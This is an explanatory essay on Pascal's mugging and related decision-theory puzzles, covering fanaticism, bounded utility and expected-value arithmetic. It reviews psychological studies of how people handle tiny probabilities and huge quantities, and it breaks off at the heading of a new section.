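# Refusing Pascal-Style Offers: Heuristic or Considered Preference?

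## What is a Pascal-style offer, and what could be overriding what?

A Pascal-style offer is a choice between keeping something modest and giving it up for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. It is named after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the better bet. Decision theorists also discuss offers with finite rewards, which raise much the same difficulty without the puzzles of infinity. A standard rule is to multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, add these up for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. If the reward is big enough, accepting has the higher total, yet many people who say they follow the rule would still refuse. Their refusal might be a mistake, a sound judgement about the offer, or a sign that they described their own values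 wrongly.

The best-known example is a three-page dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

### Bostrom's dialogue and its arithmetic

A mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten his gun, so he proposes a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will bring him double its value tomorrow. Pascal declines, and declines again when the mugger raises the offer to ten times. Asked how likely the mugger is to keep his word, Pascal says perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then promises 2,000 times the wallet's contents, which at that probability would return two wallets for one on average. Pascal reasonably replies that 1 in 1,000 was his chance of getting 100 livres, ten times the 10 livres in his wallet. He thinks he is much less likely to get 20,000, and doubts that the mugger even has the money.

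The mugger gets around this by claiming magical powers, so that his means no longer limit what he can deliver. He then asks Pascal for a single credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that he has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal answers 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger names a prize only after hearing this answer. The order matters because Pascal has already committed himself to one probability for promises of every size, so the mugger can choose a prize large enough to outweigh it.

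Pascal values his 10 livres at one happy day of life. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days (10¹⁶) would make the deal exactly fair, since 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 1. The mugger feels generous and promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸):

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days, in return for 1.

Pascal can't find a flaw in the mathematics. He wonders aloud whether he might be confused about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that his own powers are strictly finite. Pascal then hands over his wallet.

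The 100 days are an *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its value. Pascal will get either 10¹⁸ days, with a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, or nothing. If he could take the same bet an immense number of times, his average gain per bet would approach 100 days.

Bostrom's Pascal can't justify keeping his wallet, given what he has told the mugger about his values. He maximises expected utility, measures utility in happy days without any upper limit, holds that 2,000 days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and rejects both risk aversion and any discount on days far in the future. Even a small discount would justify refusing. A thousand quadrillion days is about 2.7 quadrillion years, but someone who discounted the future by 1 per cent a year would value it at about a century of happiness, which at odds of 10⁻¹⁶ comes to less than a millionth of a second.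 Because Pascal doesn't discount, the values he professes and the credence he has just announced imply that refusing means giving up 99 expected days.

### Value, utility and fanaticism

The standard theory is less strict than Pascal's creed. Kosonen, in the introductory essay *Expected Value Fanaticism*, describes maximising expected *utility* as the usual response to risk. Utility is a number representing how strongly an agent prefers an outcome when choosing among gambles, and it need not be the same as value. As Wilkinson (2022) explains in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, utility can be any increasing function of value, including one that flattens out.

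Suppose that Pascal's utility rose only with the square root of the extra days. The mugger's prize would then carry 10⁹ units of utility, its expected utility would be 10⁻⁷, and Pascal would keep a wallet worth 1 unit. But the mugger can overcome these diminishing returns by raising his offer. At 10³⁴ days, the square root is 10¹⁷ and the expected utility is 10, so Pascal again has to hand over his wallet.

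A ceiling is different. *Bounded utility* never exceeds some limit, however good the outcome. If no number of extra days could be worth more than a million units to Pascal, then the best promise anyone could make him at these odds has an expected utility of 10⁻¹⁰, and he can send the mugger away without hearing the number. (At odds of better than one in a million, a large enough prize could still tempt him.)

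Somebody with bounded utility can sincerely say that each extra happy day is as good as the last. *In Defense of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) explains that the value of happy lives can rise linearly while the utility that governs choice levels off. Saying that the thousandth day is worth as much as the first therefore doesn't tell us what a person would risk to get more days, but Bostrom's Pascal has told us that as well.

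*Fanaticism* is the view that any sure finite good is worse than a chance, however tiny, of some large enough finite good. In Wilkinson's exact version, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V such that getting V with probability ε, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain. *Moderation* is any view that rejects this. A fanatic can still refuse a long shot if its payoff is too small. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on value is a fanatic, since any V above v/ε meets the condition. The square-root Pascal is also a fanatic, even though he does not value days in proportion to their number. Fanaticism is therefore a weaker claim than the rule of maximising expected value, and Wilkinson defends it on premises weaker than that rule.

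A Pascal-style offer does not need a mugger either. In Barrett's example, a donor can save 1,000 lives for certain through an anti-malaria charity, or fund research on a mythical substance that has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. Nobody is threatening or bargaining with the donor, and the probability is stipulated, so the donor cannot dispute it. The research has an expected value of a billion lives, yet Barrett finds it extremely counterintuitive to fund it. The name *Pascal's mugging* is best kept for the narrower case in which a stranger makes the offer or threat and gives no good evidence for it. Distrust of strangers may explain much of the reluctance to accept a mugger's offer, but it cannot explain reluctance to fund the research.

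Rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features. It favours giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of enormous gain, it permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or it denies that "better than" is transitive (that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C).

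### Five dollars against 3^^^^3 lives

Bostrom took the name of his dialogue from Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" (the simulated world where everyone in the story lives) to run a computer program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. The computer scientist Donald Knuth devised the arrow notation. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows stack the exponents, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. Even 3^^^3, which has one arrow fewer than the mugger's number, is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and writing out its digits would take far more material than there are atoms in the known universe.

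The number is deliberately absurd, but it is also very short to write down, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on that. He was thinking about Solomonoff induction, a formal scheme that makes a hypothesis less probable the longer the computer program needed to describe it. Each extra binary digit in the program roughly halves the probability. Adding an arrow to the number lengthens the description by only a symbol or so, which lowers the threat's probability far less than it raises the number of lives. Yudkowsky remarks that if you wrote a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1, and multiplied that fraction by 3^^^^3, the result would still be pretty much 3^^^^3.

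Bostrom's Pascal was arguably careless to settle on one credence for promises of every size, but Yudkowsky's version of the problem doesn't depend on this. His victim lets the probability fall as the threat grows, but it falls too slowly to help. According to the entry on *Pascal's mugging* on the forum LessWrong, if utilities can grow much faster than probabilities shrink, tiny chances of vast outcomes come to dominate all of the agent's decisions. The entry also reports a proof by Peter de Blanc that an agent's expected utilities are undefined if it gives some probability to every computable hypothesis and has no limit on utility.

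Yudkowsky would not pay the five dollars, and would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than pay because he thought it rational. He is puzzled about where this resistance comes from. A mind that ran strictly on Solomonoff induction would accept whatever answer came out, without looking for reasons to reject it. He does look for reasons, so he must be comparing the answer with something else. He considers several possibilities. He may have an instinct to resist exploitation by arguments "anyone could make". He may be dissatisfied with any plan that will most probably end in a loss. He may ignore sufficiently small probabilities entirely. Or he may be wrong, and ought to worry more about some "Unseen Magical Prankster" than about the probable fate of the human species. He leaves the question open, adding that he might have an answer if he could formalise whichever inner criterion produces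 his resistance.

The causes he suspects would lead people to refuse different offers. A guard against arguments anyone could make would explain refusing to give the mugger five dollars, but hardly turning down Barrett's research project, where nobody is trying to exploit the donor. A dislike of probable losses would explain both refusals, but it would also rule out many good bets, such as paying $5 for a one-in-ten chance of $1,000, which will probably lose the $5. The dislike is strong all the same. *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on whether one can accept "predictably losing", describes such losses as what had seemed the key problem with fanaticism, and treats the mugging's adversary and its "made-up" probability as further complications. A habit of ignoring small probabilities is a better explanation, since someone with that habit would refuse the mugger and the research but could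 still take the $5 bet. They would then need to explain how low a probability must be to count as small.

### Shortcuts, stated values and volition

We need four terms to ask whether one of these instincts *overrides* what a person wants. A *heuristic* is a mental or formal shortcut that gives an answer without weighing everything relevant. A flash of suspicion can be a heuristic, and so can a formula that leaves out something the person cares about. *Stated values* are what a person says they want, such as "each extra happy day is worth as much as the last". A *considered preference* is one that the person keeps after learning the facts, reasoning carefully and seeing its consequences. *Volition* is what a person wants, on reflection, to be moved by, which may differ from the impulse or rule that actually moves them.

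This use of "volition" is close to Yudkowsky's in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay about what it would mean for a powerful AI to do what people really want. In his simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, while his volition is for box B. The case is easy because Fred has one clear goal and one false belief. A person who turns down a Pascal-style offer may have every fact right, and it can still be unclear whether their volition is to keep the wallet or to gain the expected days.

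A refusal can also be both a heuristic and a considered preference. Someone may refuse the mugger immediately out of suspicion, spend an hour working through the arithmetic, and still refuse. A preference is considered if it survives reflection, however the person first reached it, so evidence that a shortcut produced the refusal does not alone show that the refusal went against the person's wishes.

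### Three diagnoses and a reverse charge

Take someone who professes everything that Bostrom's Pascal professes, accepts the arithmetic, and keeps the wallet anyway.

Perhaps *a shortcut has overridden the person's values*. They want happy days in proportion to their number and believe the 10⁻¹⁶, but some reflex rounded it to zero or failed to register how large 10¹⁸ is. In that case they have lost 99 expected days and should welcome being persuaded to accept. Wilkinson offers some support for this view, arguing that people mishandle small probabilities so often, sometimes treating even 1 per cent as nothing, that their intuitions about such cases deserve little weight. Barrett accepts the warning about first intuitions but replies that the conviction against fanaticism grows stronger and more considered with reflection. The diagnosis also relies on a standard it cannot prove the person holds.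 Calling a behaviour a bias requires a standard to compare it with, as the LessWrong post *Real-life expected utility maximization* points out, and here that standard is the person's professed rule of maximising expected value. If they never really held that rule, the charge of bias fails and gives them no new reason to adopt it.

Another possibility is that *the refusal reflects a correct belief about the offer*. On this view, the person's mistake was to say 10⁻¹⁶. If they had kept to Pascal's earlier thought that bigger promises are less credible, they might have given the promise of 10¹⁸ days a probability below 10⁻¹⁸. The expected prize would then be worth less than the single day they would give up, so refusing would maximise expected value and nothing would be overriding it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, defends a related idea in *An epistemic defense of rounding down*.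 It argues that evidence is usually too coarse to settle a definite probability for very improbable outcomes, which sometimes gives people good reason to round such probabilities to zero. This seems quite likely to be at least part of the explanation when a real person refuses such an offer from a man in an alley. But the probability in Barrett's donor case is stipulated, so anyone who accepts that figure and still refuses needs another explanation.

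It may instead be that *the stated values misdescribe the person*. They claimed to have unbounded utility and no aversion to risk, but perhaps their utility has a ceiling, or they care how likely they are to get anything at all. Few people have tested their stated values against 10¹⁸ of anything, so how they respond to the offer may be better evidence of their values than what they said beforehand. But any mistake could be explained as an unusual preference in this way. A gambler who bets on black because red has come up six times is making a mistake about roulette, even if he also likes black. We need evidence that the refusal is a considered preference before we can count it against the stated values.

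Discussions of the mugging often skip the possibility that the gut feeling against the offer is right about the probability, in which case neither the person nor the theory is at fault. In *People neglect small probability events*, for example, the LessWrong contributor XiXiDu wrote that a utility maximiser can reject the mugging only on a strong gut feeling that something is wrong, and that the fault must lie either in human nature or in the formal theory.

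All three diagnoses treat the refusal as the thing that needs explaining. In another post, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, XiXiDu argues that people developed the toolkit called rationality to help them reach their goals, but that its rules and heuristics also alter and delete those goals. On this view, the person to worry about is Bostrom's Pascal, who pays. He wanted to keep his wallet when the conversation began, but gave it up because of a multiplication. If on reflection he would rather have acted on his suspicion than on the result, then the rule overrode his volition, even if paying is called "rational".

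The reverse charge and the claim that the stated values misdescribe the person share the premise that the person does not ultimately want to maximise expected value. The reverse charge adds that adopting the rule pushed the person's choices, and in time perhaps their goals, away from what they wanted. It needs the same sort of evidence. Pascal might think the evening over and be glad that the arithmetic corrected him, as Fred would be glad if somebody pointed him to box B.

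## How do people handle tiny probabilities and enormous amounts?

Pascal has to grasp a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ and a prize of 10¹⁸ days to judge the mugger's offer by its numbers. Psychologists and economists have been testing people on much less extreme numbers since the 1970s. Some subjects treated a 1 per cent risk as zero, while others in the same experiment paid far more than eliminating it was worth.

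### Ignored or exaggerated

*Prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known account of how people choose between gambles. They put hypothetical choices to students and university staff in Israel. In one, 95 people chose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain (about a month's income for a family at the time) and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. The gamble has the higher expected value, 3,200 pounds, but 80 per cent of them chose the certain sum. When the researchers turned the sums into losses, 92 per cent chose the gamble.

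People responded differently to very small chances. Kahneman and Tversky asked 72 people to choose between 5 pounds for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 5,000. The expected values are equal, but 72 per cent chose the gamble. With losses, 83 per cent chose to lose 5 pounds for certain rather than run a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing 5,000. So most people chose the equivalent of a lottery ticket in the first case and of insurance in the second. Bostrom's mugger offers something like a lottery ticket, and Yudkowsky's mugger, who makes a threat, offers something like insurance. Going by these answers, both muggers would find many people willing to pay.

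People also pay more attention to the size of the prize when the odds are poor. Kahneman and Tversky asked 66 people to choose between a 90 per cent chance of 3,000 pounds and a 45 per cent chance of 6,000, and 86 per cent preferred the 3,000. When they divided both probabilities by 450, to 0.2 and 0.1 per cent, 73 per cent preferred the 6,000, even though the smaller prize was still twice as likely.

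These patterns have held up well. IPS News reported in *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) that a team had put the 1979 questions to more than 4,000 people in 19 countries, with the sums updated and adjusted for local incomes. The team found the same tendencies on 16 of the 17 questions.

In Kahneman and Tversky's theory, however, people sometimes ignore a small chance instead of exaggerating it. A person first *edits* a gamble to make it simpler. A 49 per cent chance of 101 pounds becomes an even chance of 100, and extremely unlikely outcomes may be dropped. The person then evaluates the gamble by multiplying the value of each remaining outcome by a *decision weight*, which depends on the probability but need not equal it. A 1 in 1,000 chance that isn't dropped gets a weight greater than 0.001. Kahneman and Tversky left their weighting curve undefined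 near its ends because they thought people comprehend extreme probabilities so poorly that they either ignore a highly unlikely event or overweight it.

### What prospect theory predicts about the mugger

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman published a version with an explicit formula, which they fitted to the choices of 25 graduate students. The weight of a probability *p* of a gain is

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

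An even chance gets a weight of about 0.42, a little less than its actual probability, while a 1 per cent chance gets about 0.055, more than five times its actual probability. A gain of *x* has a value of x^0.88, so the value of a prize grows a bit more slowly than its size. A loss of *x* counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size, which Tversky and Kahneman call *loss aversion*.

Bostrom's Pascal would be giving up a wallet worth one happy day for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ days. At such a small probability the bottom of the fraction is practically 1, which leaves:

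Weight of the chance: (10⁻¹⁶)^0.61 = 10^−9.76, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰

Value of the prize: (10¹⁸)^0.88 = 10^15.84, or about 6.9 × 10¹⁵

Weight times value: about 1.2 million

Value of the lost wallet: −2.25

The formula therefore predicts that people will pay, and more readily than the expected-value maximiser in Bostrom's dialogue. Bostrom's Pascal needs a promise of more than 10¹⁶ days before he gives up his wallet, but someone who chose by this formula would need only about 310 billion days. At odds of 10⁻¹⁶, that promise has an expected value of less than three seconds.

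This happens because the two exponents differ. Suppose the mugger keeps the expected value fixed at 100 days while making the prize bigger and the chance smaller. The weight on the chance shrinks with the power 0.61, but the value of the prize grows with the power 0.88, so their product rises. Each time he cuts the chance by a factor of a thousand and multiplies the prize by a thousand, his offer becomes about six and a half times as attractive.

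Overweighting therefore cannot explain why people refuse Pascal-style offers, because it pushes them towards accepting. Dropping the probability can explain it. If 10⁻¹⁶ disappears in the editing, its weight is zero and only the loss of a wallet remains. Disbelief can also explain it, but someone who followed the formula would refuse 10¹⁸ days only if they thought the chance was below about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, whereas someone who maximises expected days would already refuse at 10⁻¹⁸. People might also refuse because 10¹⁸ days doesn't seem to them much more than a few thousand. Someone whose exponent for value was below about 0.56, instead of 0.88, would turn down this offer, though the mugger could then make a bigger one.

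Tversky and Kahneman's students priced 1 to 99 per cent chances of winning up to $400. A curve that fits those choices may be badly wrong for probabilities fourteen orders of magnitude smaller, so it does not predict how people would respond to a mugger's offer. If most people would refuse to hand over their wallets, the formula does not apply to such offers, and the older idea that people discard some chances before weighing them looks more useful.

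### Dismissing a 1 per cent chance, or worrying about it

The clearest evidence that some people discard small chances comes from insurance. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance over repeated rounds. In their first experiment, the possible loss was $4 and its probability ranged from 1 to 90 per cent. Average bids were close to the expected loss at every probability except the lowest. At 1 per cent, the bids fell into two clusters, one at zero and the other well above the expected loss of 4 cents. When the researchers raised the loss to $40 and ran 50 rounds at the same 1 per cent probability, the split persisted to the end.

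Practice unsurprisingly failed to help, because a 1 per cent loss has about a 60 per cent chance of never occurring in 50 independent rounds. Somebody who bid nothing would often have finished the session feeling vindicated.

Wilkinson cites this study when he argues that people treat low probabilities as zero. He says the subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss, but his summary leaves out the subjects who bid high, and a $40 loss is not catastrophic. The high bidders matter here because they are the people a mugger would want to threaten. An average across both groups would also be misleading, because few subjects bid close to it.

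People remain split when the stakes are larger. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an insurance experiment with large sums of money and very small probabilities of loss. Many people would pay nothing, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the experimenters left the probabilities ambiguous instead of giving exact ones, fewer people paid nothing and the rest paid more. A real mugger's threat has no exact probability, so this suggests that vagueness could work in his favour, at least with people inclined to worry.

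People who don't insure may have a reason other than dropping the probability. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) found in a series of laboratory studies that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, and it offers two explanations. People may refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability is below some threshold, which amounts to dropping the probability. Or each extra pound lost may hurt less than the one before, so that a large loss feels less bad than its size suggests and people would rather risk it. The Israeli respondents who risked losing 4,000 pounds to avoid a sure loss of 3,000 fit this second explanation. It has no obvious bearing on Bostrom's offer, which involves a huge gain, but it could mean that people are less impressed by Yudkowsky's threat.

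Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest a less reflexive way people could end up with a threshold. They assume that people maximise expected utility but have to spend time or money to find out how likely a rare event is. If that time or money is worth more than the insurance could plausibly be, a person may never look into it. They did not test this theoretical model on anyone, but it seems a fair description of much everyday neglect of rare events. For example, few people would spend an afternoon working out whether a mugger's chance of telling the truth is 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻²⁰.

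Wilkinson gives two more examples of people ignoring small probabilities. One is a study by Gurmankin and Baron (2005), in which many respondents considered a medical operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. This is closer to really dropping a small probability than the insurance bids are. People might bid zero for insurance only because they cannot be bothered with 4 cents, but permanent harm is not trivial.

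Wilkinson's other example is fingerprint evidence. He says jurors are just as likely to convict whether the evidence has a 1 in 100, a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being a false positive. In *Comparing Categorical and Probabilistic Fingerprint Evidence*, Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich (2018) showed a nationally representative sample of adults eligible for jury service a hypothetical robbery case in which a fingerprint examiner either declared a match outright or gave a probability. The participants rated how likely it was that the defendant had left the prints and had committed the crime. A strong probabilistic match led to about the same ratings as an outright declaration. Weaker probabilistic evidence lowered the ratings, so participants did respond to probability, but beyond that they did not distinguish between prints with different match probabilities.

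Lawyers have long worried about this. According to *Statistics in the Jury Box*, studies from before the arrival of DNA evidence already suggested that jurors struggle with coincidental matches at odds of around 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. But it can be reasonable to respond similarly to very different odds. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 1 in 200 chance that someone mixed up the samples. If the odds of a coincidental match are 1 in 1,000, the total chance of a false match is about 0.6 per cent, and if they are 1 in 1,000,000, it is about 0.5 per cent. The juror has good reason to treat these cases almost alike, but would seem to an experimenter to be unable to distinguish the two odds.

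### When the outcome stirs strong feelings

Money is a fairly unemotional prize, whereas Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill people and Bostrom's promises happiness. It therefore matters whether people handle probabilities differently when they feel more strongly about the outcome.

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) proposed that the mere possibility of an exciting or frightening outcome triggers most of the feeling, so going from no chance to a 1 per cent chance makes a large difference, while going from 1 to 99 per cent makes little. In one experiment, 40 students chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When both were certain, 70 per cent took the money, but when each had only a 1 per cent chance, 65 per cent chose the kiss. In another, students said how much they would pay to avoid an electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for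 a 1 per cent chance of the shock and $10 for a 99 per cent chance. When the threat was losing $20 instead, the typical answers for the same two chances were $1 and $18.

However, a larger test did not replicate the kiss experiment. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated it as part of a big project to check well-known findings in psychology. FORRT's replication catalogue lists the attempt as a failure on its page for *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. The difference was tiny (d = −0.08, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect) and in the opposite direction from the original result, with people slightly less keen on the emotional prize when it was uncertain.

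The electric shock result has had mixed support too. *A shocking experiment* (2007) asked people to choose between lotteries over real shocks and fitted the 1992 weighting formula to their choices. The parameters were similar to those from earlier work on monetary losses. People overweighted small chances of a shock, but apparently no more than they overweight small chances of losing money.

Later work suggests a simpler explanation than a differently shaped curve. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) asked 40 students at the University of Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, from fatigue to memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs with side effects at various probabilities, the smallest being 0.5 per cent. They also chose between pairs of monetary lotteries that replaced each side effect with the sum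 the student had named. For example, a student who would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia might choose between a 15 per cent chance of fever and a 10 per cent chance of insomnia, and separately between a 15 per cent chance of losing 20 francs and a 10 per cent chance of losing 25.

The students switched their answer between the monetary and medical versions 46 per cent of the time, so they did not treat these as the same problem. They picked the option with the better expected value in 61 per cent of the monetary choices but only 49 per cent of the medical ones. Some of this switching must be noise, since people do not always give the same answer when they face the same choice twice. But when Pachur and colleagues fitted different strategies to the answers, they found that people more often traded off probability against outcome when money was at stake, and more often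 ignored probability when side effects were. A further study tracked which information people looked at and found that they paid less attention to the probabilities in the emotional choices.

Ignoring probability in this way differs from rounding it to zero, and the difference matters for Pascal-style offers. Somebody who rounds the chance to zero drops the outcome from consideration, while somebody who ignores probability still compares it with the other outcomes, as if the odds didn't matter. The choice of somebody who ignores probability then depends on which outcomes they compare. Pachur and colleagues tested *minimax*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and, for pleasant outcomes such as hotel amenities, *maximax*, the rule of choosing the option whose best outcome is best.

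A person who used minimax, choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, would refuse Bostrom's mugger, since the worst result of paying is losing the wallet. The same person would give Yudkowsky's mugger the five dollars, since the worst result of refusing is 3^^^^3 deaths. Under maximax, which considers only the best possible result of each option, Bostrom's Pascal would pay. So evidence that people ignore probabilities when they are upset or excited does not by itself predict that they will refuse, and for threats it may well predict that they will pay.

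### Learning about rare events from experience

In all of these experiments, people read or heard the probabilities. Outside a laboratory, they mostly learn about rare events from whether they encounter them. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) compared learning from descriptions with learning from experience in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They gave six problems to 100 students. Half read a description of each gamble. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice that counted.

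One of the problems was a choice between 3 points for certain and a 10 per cent chance of 32 points. Of the students who read the description, 48 per cent took the gamble, compared with 20 per cent of those who had pressed the buttons. The button-pressers typically made only about 15 presses in total, seven or eight for each button. At that rate nearly half of them could be expected never to see the 32 points, so the gamble would have looked like a button that gave nothing. Small samples therefore explain much of the difference, and people who learn in this way tend to act as if rare events were rarer than they are.

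This may help to explain why a real stranger with an extravagant promise would get fewer takers than the 1979 answers suggest. The mugger describes the gamble, but his victim also draws on experience. Most adults have met plenty of promises that were too good to be true, and few if any were kept. Even a lifetime of experience couldn't teach anyone the difference between zero and 10⁻¹⁶, though. A person who drew once a second for 80 years at those odds would have about a 1 in 4 million chance of ever seeing the prize.

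People can also misjudge how likely something is before they start to weigh it. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people to estimate how often various causes of death occur. People overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones, and they exaggerated some specific causes whatever their true frequency. Overestimating rare events would again make people too receptive to the mugger, if they assigned a probability to his claim at all. It would not affect Barrett's donor, who already knows the odds.

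### Birds, pandas and refugees

People also have trouble with the size of the prize. In a well-known survey, Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked people how much their households would pay for nets to stop migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group heard that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Reacting about equally to very different quantities is called *scope insensitivity*.

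If Pascal felt about happy days as these people felt about birds, he could easily refuse the mugger without ignoring any probabilities or doubting anybody's word. A hundredfold increase in birds, from 2,000 to 200,000, raised the average payment by a tenth. Going from one day to 10¹⁸ days takes nine hundredfold increases, so he would value the mugger's prize at 1.1⁹, or about 2.4, times as much as one day. He would turn it down unless he thought the mugger had a better than 42 per cent chance of delivering.

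The answers about birds are harder to interpret. The obvious explanation is that people failed to grasp the numbers, and instead pictured a bird with oil on its feathers, felt sorry for it and named a sum that matched the feeling. Alternatively, they may have understood the numbers and not cared about the difference. The survey also described the birds as much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent and about 2 per cent of the population. Someone who wanted the species to survive but cared little about individual birds had little reason to pay more for the larger number.

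People can give the same answer because they fail to grasp a number or because of what they prefer. A thirsty hiker who would pay no more for 200 litres of water than for 20 knows that 200 is more, but has no use for the rest. Someone who refuses 10¹⁸ happy days because the number just sounds like "a lot", as a million would, might change their mind if they grasped its size, but someone who understands the number and doesn't want that many days won't. The bird survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it took a single answer from each person, but experiments in which people reconsider their choices can help.

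Some experiments suggest that feeling does get in the way of counting. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish *valuation by calculation*, in which each addition to a quantity has a fairly constant effect on how much people value it, from *valuation by feeling*, which is relatively insensitive to quantity. They asked people how much they would donate to save either one panda or four. Some saw each panda as a dot on a map, and their average donation rose from about $12 for one to $22 for four. Others saw a photograph for each panda, and gave about $19 in either case. People in both groups could count to four, so they had not failed to understand the number. They just didn't use it when they had a photograph to react to. (Even the people who saw dots did not offer four times as much for four pandas.)

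As the number of lives at risk goes up, each life seems to matter less to people. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic, Johnson and Friedrich (1997) called this *psychophysical numbing*. They told people about a plan to provide clean water that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. People thought the plan more worthwhile when the camp held 11,000 refugees than when it held 250,000. They also asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save from a disease to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 if it killed 290,000.

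That works out at about $1,100 a life for the smaller disease and $100 a life for the larger one. The respondents must have noticed the figures, since their answers followed them closely. They seem to have cared about the share of the problem that the money would solve. On reflection, they might defend this, or they might be embarrassed to learn that they had priced some people's lives at a tenth of others'. Either way, it is hard to say how such a person would value the mugger's prize, because it is not a share of any obvious total. It offers 10¹⁸ happy days, which is many trillions of times longer than Pascal could otherwise expect to live.

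These studies on quantities measured how much people value saving more birds or lives. None involved a gamble, so they don't show how much people would risk to save more. A person could pass every test of scope sensitivity and still refuse to fund the research in Barrett's example.

### What people pay for a St Petersburg gamble

The gamble that comes closest to combining a tiny chance with an enormous prize is the St Petersburg game, which the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli invented in 1713. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and doubles with each further toss. Every possible toss adds a dollar to the expected value (½ × $2, then ¼ × $4, then ⅛ × $8), and since there is no limit to the number of tosses, the total is infinite. Bernoulli suspected that people would not pay much to play because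 they neglect unlikely events.

Hayden and Platt (2009) tested this in *The Mean, the Median, and the St. Petersburg Paradox*, paying out real money on one version of the game and asking about several hypothetical ones. Their subjects typically bid less than twice the smallest prize, or less than $4 in the version above. Limiting the number of tosses, which removes the rarest and largest prizes, hardly changed the bids, but letting people play many times changed them a lot. Hayden and Platt think people were bidding roughly the *median* prize, the amount the player has an even chance of reaching or beating, instead of the average.

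The 1992 version of prospect theory does badly here as well. It implies that people should pay any price to play, because value grows faster than weight shrinks, which is also why it favours paying the mugger.

Ordinary doubts about whether the casino can pay cannot explain such low bids. Even if the casino pays out at most a billion dollars, the game's expected value is about $30. People who bid less than $4 must also be giving little weight to prizes that any casino could afford, such as $64 or $128. Someone who bids the median payout does this, and would refuse every Pascal-style offer, because the median result of a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of a prize is nothing.

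But people do not always judge a gamble by its median result. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents preferred a 1 in 1,000 chance of 5,000 pounds to a certain 5 pounds, although the median result of that gamble is also nothing. Millions of Americans pay $2 for a Powerball ticket with about a 1 in 292 million chance of the jackpot, though some may be paying for the fun of it. The presentation may matter. A lottery ticket has one big prize and the buyer thinks about little else, while in the St Petersburg game the big prizes come at the end of a long list that starts with $2. A Pascal-style offer looks more like the lottery ticket, so it is even more puzzling if people refuse it.

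These experiments used much larger probabilities than Bostrom's dialogue does. McClelland and colleagues tested probabilities as low as 1 in 100, Pachur and colleagues 1 in 200, and Kahneman and Tversky 1 in 1,000. The mugger's 10⁻¹⁶ is ten trillion times smaller than 1 in 1,000. The fingerprint study used odds as low as 1 in 1,000,000, by Wilkinson's account, but its participants were rating evidence and had nothing to gain or lose. Even the odds of winning the Powerball jackpot are more than 30 million times better than the mugger's.

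Only the St Petersburg game involves such small probabilities and large prizes, at least in theory. The chance of getting 53 tails in a row is about 10⁻¹⁶, and if the next toss is heads, the player wins about $18 quadrillion. That is about 200 times the world's annual output, so a player who gives the prize no weight may be ignoring a tiny probability or may have realized that nobody could pay.

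## Is refusing a sound judgement about the offer?

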